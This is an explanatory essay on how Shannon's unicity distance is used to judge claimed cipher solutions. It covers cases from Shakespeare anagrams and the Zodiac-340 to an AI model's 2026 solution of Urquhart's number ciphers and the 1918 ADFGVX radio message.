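Searchers who also rearrange the letters have even more freedom. In a 2016 book, the Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argued that Shakespeare and the poet Henry Constable had hidden each other's names in their sonnets. She rearranged some of the letters in the line "MY LOVE MY TRUETH AND BLACK DISDAIND ESTATE" to spell HENRY CONSTABLE. The same line also contains the letters needed to spell the name of the footballer DAVID BECKHAM.

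Shapiro discusses a similar claim by R. H. Winnick at greater length. In 2009 Winnick argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of Henry Wriothesley, Earl of Southampton, in the *Sonnets*, because three lines contain every letter of WRIOTHESLEY twice. A simpler case, with one eleven-letter name hidden once in one line, shows how much freedom such a search allows. Choosing one of about 2,100 lines contributes 11 bits, choosing 11 letters from a line of about 45 adds 33, and putting them in order adds 25. The total is about 69.5 bits, which gives a unicity distance of nearly 20 letters, longer than the 11-letter name.

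Only three lines meet Winnick's stricter demand that every letter of Wriothesley appear twice, but Shapiro calculated that close to three should meet it by chance. Winnick had also checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often there. He conceded that statistics could not prove his claim, but argued that the letters lie close together in the three lines and that those lines are especially important in the poems. Shapiro dismisses both arguments as rationalisations, because a searcher can nearly always find something special about a result after finding it; evenly spread letters, for example, could have seemed deliberate too.

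Some choices add only a few bits. Trying a strict method on a hundred different messages adds 6.6 bits, which two more letters of text would offset. Accepting any of eight languages adds three bits. Choices that the solver makes again at every letter or word add many more, because their total grows with the message.

### The Friedmans' criteria

Long before anyone applied Shannon's formula to the *Sonnets*, William and Elizebeth Friedman, a married couple who were both professional codebreakers, examined the many ciphers that people had claimed to find in Shakespeare's works, usually as proof that Francis Bacon had written them. According to Colombo (2026), their critique helped establish the methodological standards of modern cryptanalysis. The Friedmans judged the claimed ciphers by two main criteria.

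The plaintext has to make sense in the language its author supposedly used. Shakespeare Authorship's *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* requires the text to be grammatical, which rules out "Hearts green slow mud", and meaningful, which rules out "Pain is a brown Sunday". It doesn't require the text to be true, since the writer of a secret message can lie.

The rules also have to be unambiguous. According to the website David Hurley in Japan, two cryptanalysts working independently should reach identical answers. An Italian romance of 1499, the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, meets both requirements. The first letters of its 38 chapters, taken in order, form a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia", and anyone who applies the rule will get the same sentence. Two people looking for names in Scarry's line, however, might find different ones, such as Constable and Beckham.

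The unicity distance puts numbers on these criteria. The redundancy, R, measures how unlikely a random string is to make sense, and the key entropy, H(K), measures how much freedom the rules leave the solver. A sensible plaintext is good evidence only when the message has enough redundancy to outweigh that freedom.

### Counting every answer the solver would have accepted

People who defend doubtful solutions sometimes offer probabilities. Shapiro reports that in every such calculation he reviewed, the claimant had worked out only the chance of finding the particular message they hoped to find. For LO: LESTER, that would be 24 chances in 110 billion, or about 1 in 4.6 billion. The figure is correct for that one message, but the solver would have accepted thousands of other notes, and including them makes the calculated chance of an accident 10,000 times higher. Likewise, a searcher who found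 WRIOTHESLEY in the *Sonnets* might have announced any of a hundred other names just as readily.

Even an anagram can be convincing if only a few answers would be acceptable. François Rabelais published *Pantagruel* under the name Alcofribas Nasier, an anagram of his own. Shapiro asks whether a reader could have trusted the anagram without other evidence. He supposes that only ten French writers had the skill to write the book, so only ten names would count as solutions. He treats the letters as if they were drawn from an alphabet of 15 equally common letters, which gives 15¹⁶, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸, possible 16-letter strings.

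The 16 letters of the pseudonym have 16! / (3! × 2 × 2 × 2), or about 436 billion, different arrangements, because A occurs three times and I, R and S twice each. Shapiro gives the total as 4.4 billion. The chance that one of the ten names fits by accident is therefore about 1 in 1.5 million, not 1 in 150 million as he calculates. He also assumes only a 1 in 100 chance that the author would have used an anagram at all. With the corrected figure, the odds in favour of a real anagram are still about 15,000 to 1, but they would be much lower if any French name were acceptable.

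### Misspellings in the Zodiac cipher

Real messages contain mistakes, and a solver who corrects them is making free choices. In 1969 the Zodiac killer, who murdered people near San Francisco, sent a message of 340 symbols. David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke announced a solution in December 2020, and the FBI confirmed it. The decoded message begins "I hope you are having lots of fan in trying to catch me", with "fan" for "fun". Other errors include "sooher" for "sooner".

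The killer used 63 different symbols, so common letters had several each. He also rearranged the message, so the solver reads most of it diagonally, moving one row down and two columns across each time. The last two rows run normally, but six of their nine words are backwards. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that so many complications, plus the spelling mistakes, would allow other readings.

von zur Gathen, in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, answers this by counting the complications as part of the key. He found 21 places where the text departs from a clean encipherment, including misspellings, filler letters and one letter in the wrong column. To be generous, he allowed for 25 arbitrary changes anywhere in the message.

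| Part of the key | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter behind each of the 63 symbols | 296.1 |
| The division of the grid into sections | 14.7 |
| The reading order, including reversed words | 7.7 |
| Changes to 25 letters | 244.1 |
| Total | 562.6 |

Allowing 25 letters to be changed accounts for more than two-fifths of the total, far more than the strange reading order does. Von zur Gathen uses the killer's own writing to estimate the redundancy of his language at about 3.7 bits per symbol. This gives a unicity distance of 152 symbols, or 80 if only the substitution is counted.

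Von zur Gathen described the system after the solution was known, so he may have missed options that the solvers would also have accepted. His count of possible keys would then be too low. But the 340 symbols supply nearly 700 bits of redundancy beyond the 563 that the key uses up, so the undercount would have to be enormous to put the solution in doubt.

The killer also sent two much shorter messages, one with a single line of cipher and the other with two. The cipher blogger Klaus Schmeh called them virtually unsolvable in ScienceBlogs' *Is the second Zodiac Killer message a fake* (2018), because nobody could tell a correct solution from a false one. Anyone who announces a reading of either message needs other evidence for it.

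### Two short Playfair messages

Schmeh also set a series of challenges that showed what happens near the unicity distance. He used the Playfair cipher, which replaces letters in pairs according to their positions in a secret five-by-five square of letters, with I and J sharing a place. Moving a row from the top of the square to the bottom, or a column from one side to the other, leaves the cipher unchanged, so there are 24! different keys, or 79 bits. This gives a unicity distance of about 22 letters.

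Solvers deciphered his messages of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. The 26-letter message, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, ranks first under all the larger statistical models of English that Richard Bean and Louie Helm later tried. In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm report scoring billions of candidate sentences for the last two challenges, which had 24 and 22 letters. The high-ranking candidates included WOULD EVERYONE CARE FOR IT, THE VERDICT WOULD BE HALF and WE ARE CREATING A BOLD PILOT. Some of the candidates were already on the web in other contexts.

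In June 2024 they sent Schmeh their million best candidates for each message. He replied that the intended solution was in the top 5,000 for the 22-letter message and the top 2,000 for the 24-letter one in their better ranking. He added that both messages might be relevant for a spy. After a long search by hand, they picked out MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT and FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE.

Both answers were right, but nobody could have shown this from the ciphertexts alone. The solvers had help from the puzzles' author and had learned from the earlier messages to expect a military tone. Someone who finds an equally short message in an archive cannot ask its author for help.

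The formula predicts about three spurious solutions at 22 letters, but there were thousands. A modest error in R is enough to explain the difference, since the formula would predict about 4,000 if R were 3.05 bits instead of 3.53. Schmeh's messages also left out "the" where an ordinary writer would have included it, which made them look less like normal English than some of the false readings. Bean and Helm think FIND THE DEAD DROPS BELOW THE BRIDGE would have scored very highly.

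The ranking also depends on the language model's training data. When Bean and Helm tried a model trained on toxic web text, it gave high scores to obscene sentences. A model trained on spies' messages might have ranked the right answers near the top. A high score therefore shows that a text resembles the model's training data. This helps to find candidates but does not show which one the sender wrote.

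### The Dorabella cryptogram

Statistics can also suggest that a ciphertext hides a real message without revealing what it is. In 1897 the composer Edward Elgar sent an acquaintance, Dora Penny, a note of 87 symbols, now called the Dorabella cipher, that nobody has convincingly read. Some people think it is a hoax. Foxon, in *Artificial neural network for hoax cryptogram identification*, trained a small neural network to tell 10,000 pieces of English from 10,000 random strings, each 87 letters long, using properties such as how often letters repeat. A simple substitution doesn't change these properties, so Foxon could apply the network directly to Elgar's symbols. The network was right 99.8 percent of the time in tests, and gave the Dorabella cipher a probability of 0.9996 of being English.

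That number is easy to misread because the network had only two possible outputs, English and letters picked at random. A person who makes up a fake message does not pick letters at random, and Foxon accepts that the note could be gibberish made to look like text, another kind of cipher or enciphered shorthand. Some measurements also count against English. The note has 83 different three-letter sequences out of a possible 85, while the English samples averaged 78.5 and the random ones 84.8.

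The note has 87 letters. If it were a simple substitution cipher in ordinary English, a solver would need only 63 letters to find a solution using three-letter frequencies, and 31 to confirm it. Modern programs have still failed to solve the note, which is some evidence against this type of cipher but not against a hidden message of another kind.

New solutions tend to need corrections before they make sense. By von zur Gathen's method of counting, letting a solver change any 30 of the 87 letters gives a key entropy of about 307 bits, which makes the unicity distance 87 letters, the length of the whole note. A reading with that many corrections would have no statistical support.

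### Fluent text from a loose rule

Loose rules are more likely to mislead readers when a language model applies them. When a person gets a text out of a cipher by making arbitrary choices, the result often sounds forced, which makes readers suspicious. A language model is trained largely to predict which words are likely to come next, so with the same freedom it can produce smooth prose in the style of a sixteenth-century ambassador or a wartime spy, and another version on request. No more texts fit the ciphertext than before, but finding an attractive one takes seconds. The Friedmans' requirement that the plaintext make sense therefore excludes very little, and the reader has to rely on their requirement that the rules be unambiguous.

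A solution announced in 2025 for a coded letter from 1808 shows how fluent text can hide a lack of constraint, although there is no evidence that a language model produced the solution. John Armstrong, the American envoy in Paris, sent the letter on 20 February 1808, and it reached Secretary of State James Madison. According to the Papers of James Madison's *What We Do*, Madison learned that the State Department had no key for it and concluded that Armstrong must have meant to send it to someone else. The code has at least 1,900 numbers, as well as symbols that look like shorthand, and none of the keys the editors know fits it.

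AFIO, an American association of former intelligence officers, announced that one of its members had deciphered the letter. It published a 60-word text complaining about French treatment of American ships, and a table giving the word for each of 56 numbers. AFIO said the checks on the solution included grammar, similarity to Armstrong's other letters and a natural period style. It argued that matching the numbers to the wrong words would be highly unlikely to produce such idiomatic language.

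Comparing the table with the text shows why that argument fails. "Have" and "to" each have three numbers, and seven other words have two, so only "the" and "our" must use the same number twice in the message. Every other number could occur just once, and a number that occurs once can stand for any word that suits the sentence. The solver could have replaced "petitions" with "complaints" or "ships" with "captains" without contradicting anything.

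Choosing one word from 1,900 takes 10.9 bits, so each new number adds 10.9 bits to the key entropy in the formula. A word adds at most 10.9 bits of redundancy, even if the reader can predict it perfectly, so the message never reaches its unicity distance as long as the numbers do not repeat.

The table also has no number for "seamen", "examined", "not", "we", "shall" or "receive", though all six words are in the text. It has two numbers for "this", which the text uses only once. AFIO acknowledged that some numbers in the letter had no assigned meaning and described them as non-essential. It did not explain how the solver had arrived at the words.

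The people best placed to judge still treat the question as open. In October 2025, five months after the announcement, Tomokiyo wrote in *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (Cryptiana, 2025) that the letter remained unsolved and that the editor of the Madison papers was asking codebreakers for help.

### What the calculation leaves out

R is an average, and individual texts can differ from it. Shapiro cites an estimate that English reaches 75 percent redundancy only in passages of 20 letters or more, so the formula is least reliable for short messages, where it is needed most. Notes that are telegraphic, badly spelled or full of names are harder to tell from gibberish than ordinary prose. A safety margin covers some of this variation, but how large it should be is still an open question.

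The key entropy, H(K), can also be hard to estimate. For ciphers with several symbols per letter, the usual formula counts absurd keys, such as one that gives all the spare symbols to Z, so it overstates H(K) and makes the test stricter than necessary. Shapiro leaves transposition ciphers to future work.

The formula also leaves out most context. If a solver has good reason to expect the recipient's name in a message, the name is a crib that reduces the number of possible keys, and a text shorter than the unicity distance may become readable. Evidence from an archive can help even more, as with the French ambassador's letter of 1574, whose key came from another letter.

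Even a strong result does not guarantee that a ciphertext has only one intended reading. In 1586 the French diplomat Blaise de Vigenère described a cipher that combines two plaintexts in one ciphertext.

For these reasons, Shapiro treats a solution that fails the test as uncertain, not necessarily false. If the method is too free, however, he would regard the failure as invalidating the claim. The conclusion the solver wanted to support may still be true. Some scholars think Wriothesley was the young man of the *Sonnets*, and they may be right, but the letters in those three lines are no reason to believe it.

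## Repeating a solution step by step: Urquhart's two number ciphers

The table that AFIO published for Armstrong's letter gave outsiders little to test. In August 2026 Vals AI announced a solution to another message written in numbers. The solution matches each number to one place in a printed book, so anyone with the book can repeat the work.

Sir Thomas Urquhart (1611–1660) was a Scottish writer and royalist, known mainly for translating Rabelais into English. In 1653 he published *Logopandecteision*, a half-joking plan for an artificial language. The book ends with the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each (a distich is a two-line poem). The journal *Notes and Queries* posed it as an open problem in 1899, and Klaus Schmeh included it in *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (Klausis Krypto Kolumne, 2017). *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that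 Anthropic's model solved it in 44 minutes, using 176,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), without intervention from Jaff.

### From numbers to letters

Just before the numbers, Urquhart printed 32 petitions, which he called Proquiritations. He remarked that no number could be chosen like "that of two and thirty". A poem beside the cipher promises the honest reader "his own heart's wishes, and the Author's minde", and the petitions repeatedly end with phrases such as "is the desire". Fable concluded that the petitions were the key.

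To decipher the first number in a line, a reader goes to the first petition, counts that many words and takes the first letter of the word. The second number belongs to the second petition, and so on up to the thirty-second. The second line starts again at the first petition, so each petition supplies one letter to each line. These are the letters from the first four:

| Petition | Word for line 1 | Letter | Word for line 2 | Letter |
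|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | O | 25th | M |
| 2 | 3rd | G | 15th | A |
| 3 | 27th | O | 13th | K |
| 4 | 38th | D | 6th | E |

The first line therefore begins O GOD and the second MAKE. Decoded in full, the two lines read "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND / MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF ..."

Most readers will check this in an 1834 reprint, *The works of Sir Thomas Urquhart of Cromarty, knight*, which has the petitions and the cipher on pages 412 to 417. The Maitland Club, a Scottish publishing society, printed 92 copies, but the Internet Archive has a scan. In a short report on Root.cz, *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, kjfriedo writes that the rule gives all 64 letters in that edition.

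One letter depends on how a reader counts the Latin expression "hinc inde" ("on this side and on that") in a petition. Jaff discloses that one number gives the right word only if the expression is counted as a single word. Counting it as two puts the position out by one. This is a free choice, though a small one.

Jaff calls the result "extremely self-verifying" and mentions that each line has exactly 32 letters. The letter count isn't evidence, because any rule that turns each number into one letter gives 32 letters a line. The better evidence is that a phrase ends where each line of numbers ends, and that the two lines rhyme.

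### Why earlier attempts failed

The number 20 occurs five times in the second line, where it stands for I, U, P, E and M, because the reader counts twenty words into a different petition each time. Anyone who assumed that 20 always meant the same letter was bound to fail, and so was anyone who tried to match the most common number with E. Schmeh guessed in 2017 that Urquhart had used a nomenclator, a table that gives each letter and some common words a fixed number.

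In 2019, readers of the ScienceBlogs post *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* came close to the right kind of key. A commenter called Narga noticed a Latin verse printed under the cipher, beginning PARVA PETO, and used the numbers to pick letters from it. The fifth letter is A, the third is R, and the first eight numbers give ARS TENET, which looks like the start of a Latin sentence. Another commenter, Thomas, added that the verse has 70 letters and the largest number in the cipher is 70. He also found that a later group of eight numbers gives ARS APERA.

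The rest of the message didn't read as Latin. A third commenter, davidsch, got the next eight letters to read ARMA CODA by turning the letters of one Latin word into numbers and subtracting them, then adding the numbers for part of another word. He switched to other words for later groups and said he was very unsure of the result. Letters picked from a Latin verse will often look like Latin, because the common letters come up often. Because he made a new adjustment for every group, his rule was nearly as long as the text it produced.

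Fable's rule also gives readable letters for the first eight numbers, OGODUPHO, but the same rule then gives LDKINGCH for the next eight and continues without adjustment to the end, apart from the "hinc inde" count. The largest number, 70, stands for the K of KING. Few English words begin with K, so Urquhart had to go a long way into the eleventh petition to find one.

Davidsch had even quoted Urquhart's remark about the number 32, from page 412 of the 1834 edition, and had taken it as a hint to change the method after the first 32 numbers.

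### How much freedom the Distich allows

Jaff doesn't estimate the chance that a wrong rule would produce such a text, but an estimate is easy to calculate with Shannon's formula. At 3.53 bits per letter, 64 letters have 226 bits of redundancy.

The key entropy depends on how many rules a solver might have tried. A solver could count words or letters, take first or last letters, go through the petitions forwards or backwards, or use another part of the book. A million such rules is a generous estimate, and choosing one of them takes 20 bits.

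Suppose the solver could also move one word forward or back at every position. That gives three choices, or 1.58 bits, for each letter and 101 bits for the whole message. The total is then about 121 bits, which leaves 105 bits of redundancy unused. The chance that any of these rules would turn the numbers into English by accident is about one in 3 × 10³¹.

No solver needed that much freedom. If the solver may adjust only one position by one word, choosing the position and direction adds 7 bits, for a total of 27. A message of eight letters would then reach the unicity distance, and the Distich is eight times as long.

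The formula assumes that a wrong rule produces all 26 letters equally often, which is not true of the first letters of words. About one English word in six begins with T, and very few begin with K. But E, the most common letter in English sentences, begins only about three words in a hundred, so initials are still unlikely to form a sentence by chance. With typical modern frequencies, the correction reduces the redundancy by roughly 0.2 bits per letter. This leaves the Distich with about 213 bits, which does not change the conclusion.

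### The Octastich

Urquhart published a longer cipher of the same type, the Cyphral Octastich, in his 1652 book *The Jewel*. It has eight lines of numbers followed by ten more numbers that he called a Decagram, 285 numbers in all. In a verse below it, he described the Decagram as "gather'd out of my Exskybalorum", which refers to the book's Greek-sounding alternative title. Commenters at ScienceBlogs wondered in 2019 whether a decagram was a weight, a polygon or a word of ten letters, and davidsch tested 842 ten-letter words from the book.

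Fable's rule uses pages instead of the petitions, so the first number counts words on page 1, the second on page 2, and so on. The poem's first line reads GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE, and the poem goes on to ask that King Charles the Second rule the English, Scots and Irish. It rhymes ABABABCC, the pattern of the Italian stanza called ottava rima. The Decagram gives AMEN, SO BE IT, which has ten letters.

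That ending may explain why Urquhart added a Decagram. The eight lines use 275 numbers and the book has 284 numbered pages, so nine more numbers would have reached the last page. He added ten, so the rule needs a correction because there is no page 285 for the last number.

According to the model's summary, which Jaff reproduces, the correction begins at position 159. From there on, each number refers to the page numbered one lower, so number 159 refers to page 158, number 160 to page 159, and number 285 to page 284, the last in the book. Urquhart may have used page 158 twice. The solver had to find where the shift begins, but the book's length already required a one-page shift somewhere.

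The model also suggested that the printer had accidentally repeated a number, because line 5 contains two 5s in a row. Removing one would leave 284 numbers for 284 pages. But the two 5s are at positions 154 and 155, so if one is a mistake, the shift should begin no later than position 156. In the model's reading, position 158 still gives the right letter on page 158. That letter is a T, which would turn up on the wrong page about one time in six, so this match is only weak evidence against the repeated number.

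Unlike the Distich, the poem has a gap. Nine letters in line 5, at positions 149 to 157, come out as CONERTHTO. They stand between AND and THIS USURP'D AUTHORITIE, and the model could not turn them into English by shifting pages, dropping letters or assuming misprints. "Contrary to" has the same first three letters and last two, but it is ten letters long and most of the middle is different. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog proposed that Conerth was a variant spelling of a surname connected with the de Grey family. An unfamiliar surname can account for almost any string of letters, and nothing else in the poem supports this one, so it is better to leave the gap.

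Line 4 has a smaller flaw, since the numbers that should spell IRISH give only IRSH. Urquhart may have made a mistake, or he may have shortened the word to keep the line at ten syllables.

### Checking the totals

The model's summary gives 275 readable positions. In 231, the number leads exactly to a word with the right first letter. In the other 44, the right word is one to three places away. The model attributed these differences to details of the digital text it had used, such as hyphenated words at the tops of pages, "&" signs and a Greek phrase that the transcribers had left out.

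231 and 44 do add up to 275. Adding the nine unreadable letters makes 284, but the cipher has 285 numbers, so one position is missing from the count. Perhaps the model counted the book's 284 pages instead of the 285 numbers. The summary mentions a file that lists every position with its page, word and letter, which should show which one is missing. One position in 285 can't affect the result, but the error is a reason to check the list instead of relying on the totals.

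A reader who repeats the work also needs a complete copy of the cipher. Jaff prints the 64 numbers of the Distich but not those of the Octastich, and the version on ScienceBlogs is damaged and has only 272 numbers. Line 2 has 27 numbers for 35 letters of plaintext, and line 6 has 28 for 33. The counts match in the other lines. Anyone who applies the rule to that list will read the first line correctly, but from line 3 onwards will turn to pages eight too early and get nonsense. One reader pointed out in 2017 that the list did not agree with a published count of the numbers, and davidsch counted 272 in 2019 and asked others to check.

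The Octastich needs many more corrections than the Distich, but it is also much longer. Its 275 readable letters provide about 971 bits of redundancy. The corrections cost the following:

- Choosing which 44 of the 275 positions to adjust takes about 171 bits.
- Moving each of them by one, two or three words in either direction gives six choices a time, or 114 bits.
- Choosing where the page shift begins takes 8 bits.

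These come to about 290 bits. A million candidate rules add another 20, and more than 650 bits are still left over.

This counts only the corrections the solver needed, not all those the solver would have accepted. A stricter calculation allows a movement of up to three words in either direction at every position, which gives seven choices for each letter and 772 bits in total. Adding the page shift and the million rules brings the key entropy to about 800 bits, still about 170 less than the redundancy. The Octastich therefore still passes, but a much shorter text with the same allowance would not.

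### The first word with the right letter

Another check does not depend on whether the plaintext makes sense. A person who needs a word beginning with G will usually take the first one on the page. The model reported that Urquhart nearly always did this, and that in all 231 of the exact positions the number leads to the first word on the page that begins with the required letter.

The rule doesn't require this, and it would work just as well if Urquhart had chosen the third or tenth word beginning with G. A solver also couldn't create the pattern by picking an attractive plaintext, because the cipher fixes the numbers and the book fixes the order of the words. If the rule were wrong, the numbers would lead to more or less arbitrary words, and many of them would come after another word on the page with the same initial.

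This check is weaker for small numbers. The first word on a page is always the first with its initial, whatever the rule. With typical English frequencies, the fifth word is the first with its initial about three times in four, the twentieth about one time in three and the fiftieth about one in nine. Urquhart's numbers are often small, so a count of 231 needs to be compared with the count expected by chance.

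These chances average about 44 percent across all the numbers on the ScienceBlogs list. A wrong rule should therefore hit a first word in roughly 120 of 275 positions, give or take about a dozen, but the model found 231. The estimate uses modern word frequencies and treats the words on a page as independent, but neither simplification could account for a difference of more than a hundred.

The same comparison gives a different result for the nine unreadable letters. Their numbers are 2, 1, 4, 5, 56, 5, 5, 2 and 4, and arbitrary words in those places would give nearly seven exact first-word hits on average. The model got eight and took this as a sign that it had read the numbers correctly, but eight hits are almost no evidence about whether the rule holds in that stretch.

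The habit also explains why small numbers are common in the Octastich, which people had noticed long before the solution. Kent Ramliden, a reader of Schmeh's blog, counted the numbers in both ciphers and found that 1 was the most common in the Octastich, followed by 3, 2, 4 and 6. Schmeh suggested that Urquhart had numbered letters in the order in which they first appeared. If Urquhart took the first suitable word on each page, letters such as T and A should have small numbers because words beginning with them usually come early. In the first line of the Octastich, the four Ts have the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, while the G of REGAL has 77.

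A reader can look for the same pattern in the Distich without opening the book. English words begin most often with T, A, O, I and S, and the numbers for those letters average 9.5. The five rarest initials in the message are K, U, G, N and L, whose numbers average 24. The two groups contain only 34 numbers, so this is modest support.

The Distich must also contain exceptions. Both lines need R in the eighteenth petition, and A, N and D respectively in the last three, where AND rhymes with LAND. Urquhart used two different words each time: the 3rd and 33rd for R, the 3rd and 11th for A, the 16th and 32nd for N, and the 6th and 42nd for D. At most 60 of the 64 numbers can therefore point to the first word that gives the needed letter. In all four pairs the second line uses the later word, as one would expect if he had already used the earlier one and did not want the rhyme to show.

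### Which copies contain the Distich

The main public dispute has been about the printed book. On 9 September, Schneier (2026) shared news of the solution in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*. A commenter called foo replied with a link to a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site, posted by the account reticuli-labs. The folder's name labels the contents a refutation of the Distich and includes the date 1 September, the day after Jaff's post. Foo wrote only that they were not sure what was going on, and the other commenters did not discuss the file's argument.

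KC and Robinson (2026) and others then added more comments. KC quoted an unsourced encyclopedia entry which said that someone had inspected the 1653 book in the British Library and found no cipher after the thirty-second petition, only decorative flourishes, Latin phrases and a closing statement. KC could not tell who had inspected the book.

If no copy from 1653 had the cipher, we would suspect that it was added in the 1834 edition. The rule would still be right, because it would still turn 64 numbers into a rhyming sentence. But if so, Urquhart would not be the author, and the prayer for Charles II would be a nineteenth-century joke or forgery. As with the Beale papers, a correct plaintext would not show who wrote the message.

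kjfriedo confirms that the British Library copy, which many scholars use through the database Early English Books Online, lacks the Distich. But the report adds that a copy in the National Library of Scotland, with the shelfmark H.32.a.39, has all of it, and refers to photographs published by D. P. J. A. Scheers. A third copy is in the Alexander Turnbull Library in New Zealand. Its catalogue describes a "differently set final gathering", meaning that the printer had set the type again for the last group of folded sheets. The catalogue entry does not settle whether that copy has the cipher.

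Such differences are common in books from the hand-press period, when printers often changed pages during or after a print run. Some copies could therefore lack the Distich even if others had it, and one genuine copy with it is enough to show that it wasn't invented in 1834. The British Library copy can still help test the solution because it contains the petitions. A reader can take the numbers from elsewhere and count the words in the 1653 printing instead of the reprint.

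The Octastich is also on the last leaves of its book, and the digital text that Fable used was made from a copy missing those leaves. The 1834 reprint also omits the cipher, although its title page reads "Reprinted from the original editions". Eugen Antal, who maintains an online database of unsolved ciphers, took the Octastich from a 1983 edition of *The Jewel*.

In September, in the same comments as KC and Robinson, kjfriedo reported that Glasgow's university library had supplied scans of its 1652 copy. The library confirmed that the leaves with the Octastich were original to the volume. The pages around the difficult passage are numbered without a break, so a missing or repeated page does not explain the shift. kjfriedo then checked positions 149 to 161. The first nine gave CONERTHTO again, the next gave T on the usual page, and the last three gave H, I and S with the one-page shift. The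 H at position 159 depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines.

kjfriedo considered the repeated CONERTHTO the strongest result. It does show that the digital text is accurate there and that the fault lies in Urquhart's enciphering or in the printed numbers. It is not further evidence for the rule, since a wrong rule would also give the same nonsense from two copies of the same page. The support for the rule comes from the readable positions, and in September kjfriedo had still to check most of those against the scans.

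These Glasgow findings have appeared only as blog comments. Their writer, kjfriedo, uses the same name on Root.cz, so the article and the comments count as one source. He has a long connection with the puzzle and says he brought the Distich to Schmeh's attention in 2014, under the name Hans Jahr.

David Oranchak, one of the three solvers of the Zodiac killer's 340-symbol message, separately checked Fable's solutions. On 7 November he commented in that thread that he had made a video taking viewers through the steps for both ciphers, and that the solutions "do appear to be correct". He had been unable to trace the Distich back further than the 1834 edition or the Octastich further than the 1983 edition, and he asked for help finding the originals.

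The rule for the Distich is as well established as a historical solution can be, because it needs only one small decision about counting and two people report repeating it. The rule for the Octastich is also secure despite the nine unread letters, but nobody has yet reported checking all 285 positions against a copy from 1652. The evidence that Urquhart's own printer set the Distich in 1653 is good but rests mainly on the copy in Edinburgh. Nobody has established why other copies lack it or which version came first, and finding out will require comparing the last gatherings of several surviving copies.

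## Comparing the text with facts and keys from outside

In its announcement, Vals AI added that the decoded Distich makes historical sense because Urquhart was a committed royalist. It does, but a curse on Cromwell or a lament for Charles I would have suited him just as well, so the argument rules out little besides texts that favor Parliament.

A match with a specific record rules out much more. Suppose the customs officer who read BOAT AT TEN goes to the beach, and a boat lands at ten. The officer found the shift by guessing BOAT, so the boat's arrival is only weak evidence that the shift is right. The time is stronger evidence, because the officer hadn't guessed TEN before applying the shift, and the boat could have landed at nine or at midnight. If an informer had instead mentioned a landing at ten, and the officer had looked for a shift that produced TEN, the landing would not be evidence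 for the shift, and the officer would have to judge the shift by the other letters.

The record can therefore be strong evidence for a word the solver worked out from the ciphertext without it, but it is no evidence for a word the solver took from it. A reader has to find out how the solver got each word.

### A court letter of 1670

A recent success by human codebreakers gives a standard for comparison. On 9 April 1670, William Perwich wrote in cipher from the court of Louis XIV to the English minister Lord Arlington. In August 2025, Selman challenged readers of the UK National Archives' blog to decipher the letter, as she recounts in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*. In late September she found two solutions in her inbox, one from Matthew Brown, who had worked alone, and one from a team of George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo.

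The cipher was a transposition with 20 columns, which can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, or 61 bits. That is little freedom for a message of roughly 450 letters. Perwich had also added meaningless letters called nulls. The solvers noticed eight Qs, far too many for English, and six of them were near the right-hand edge. This suggested that he had filled the ends of his lines with nulls.

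Assuming that some letters are nulls, which carry no meaning, is risky because a solver who may discard any letter can find NAZI in GENERALIZATION. Nulls at the ends of lines are much easier to defend than letters dropped wherever they spoil a word. Even so, Selman says that without Perwich's own key, nobody can be certain how many nulls there are.

According to the deciphered text, the soldiers grumbled that the king had grown cool towards them and was "wholly given up to his mistresses". Selman accepted the solutions partly because the Venetian ambassador had reported some of the same gossip on the same day. This match is good evidence because putting 20 columns in order gives a solver almost no chance to insert a particular rumour.

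The two solutions also support each other. If the columns and nulls had allowed several messages, people working separately would probably have found different ones. Agreement between two runs of the same language model would be weaker evidence, because the same training texts would bias both runs toward the same words.

The solvers left part of the letter unread. Perwich used numbers for some names and places, and Selman thinks nobody can break this second system without its key. She offers tentative meanings from the historical context: 97 for the Dutch, 96 for the finance minister Colbert, and both 60 and 61 for the king. If 97 does mean the Dutch, Perwich wrote that the mistresses were "no enemies" to them. But a historian can't cite the letter as evidence of that, because Selman inferred the meaning of 97 from her knowledge of the period, not from the cipher.

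### The German radio message of 27 November 1918

The solution that prinz published in September 2026 also matches a dated record. A German station transmitted the encrypted message sixteen days after the armistice, using a cipher called ADFGVX. Williams (2026) explains in *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* that the Germans chose those six letters because their Morse signals are easy to tell apart.

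The system has two stages. The first, as prinz explains, uses a square of 36 cells for the letters and digits, which starts with a keyword. If the keyword is ISLAND, the square could be:

| | A | D | F | G | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | I | S | L | A | N | D |
| **D** | B | C | E | F | G | H |
| **F** | J | K | M | O | P | Q |
| **G** | R | T | U | V | W | X |
| **V** | Y | Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
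| **X** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Each letter becomes the names of its row and column, so BOAT is DA FG AG GD. In the second stage, a transposition, the sender writes these symbols in rows under another keyword. If the keyword is SHIP, the first row is DAFG and the second is AGGD. The sender then transmits the columns in the alphabetical order of their keyword letters (H, I, P, S), which gives AGFGGDDA. The two halves of the letter B are now the seventh and first symbols, and a codebreaker can't count how often each letter occurs until the halves are back together.

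That made single messages very hard to break. According to the US War Department's *General Solution for the ADFGVX Cipher System*, codebreakers had three methods at the end of the war, and all three needed several messages in the same key with some convenient feature, such as similar beginnings. The department's own general method used twelve messages. In an appendix, the French general Givierge warns that the chances of recovering the key from one message are "quite small".

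The hard part is searching for the key. In theory, 85 letters are enough to identify it. There are 36! ways to fill the square and 19! ways to order 19 columns, which gives a key space of 195 bits and a unicity distance of about 55 letters.

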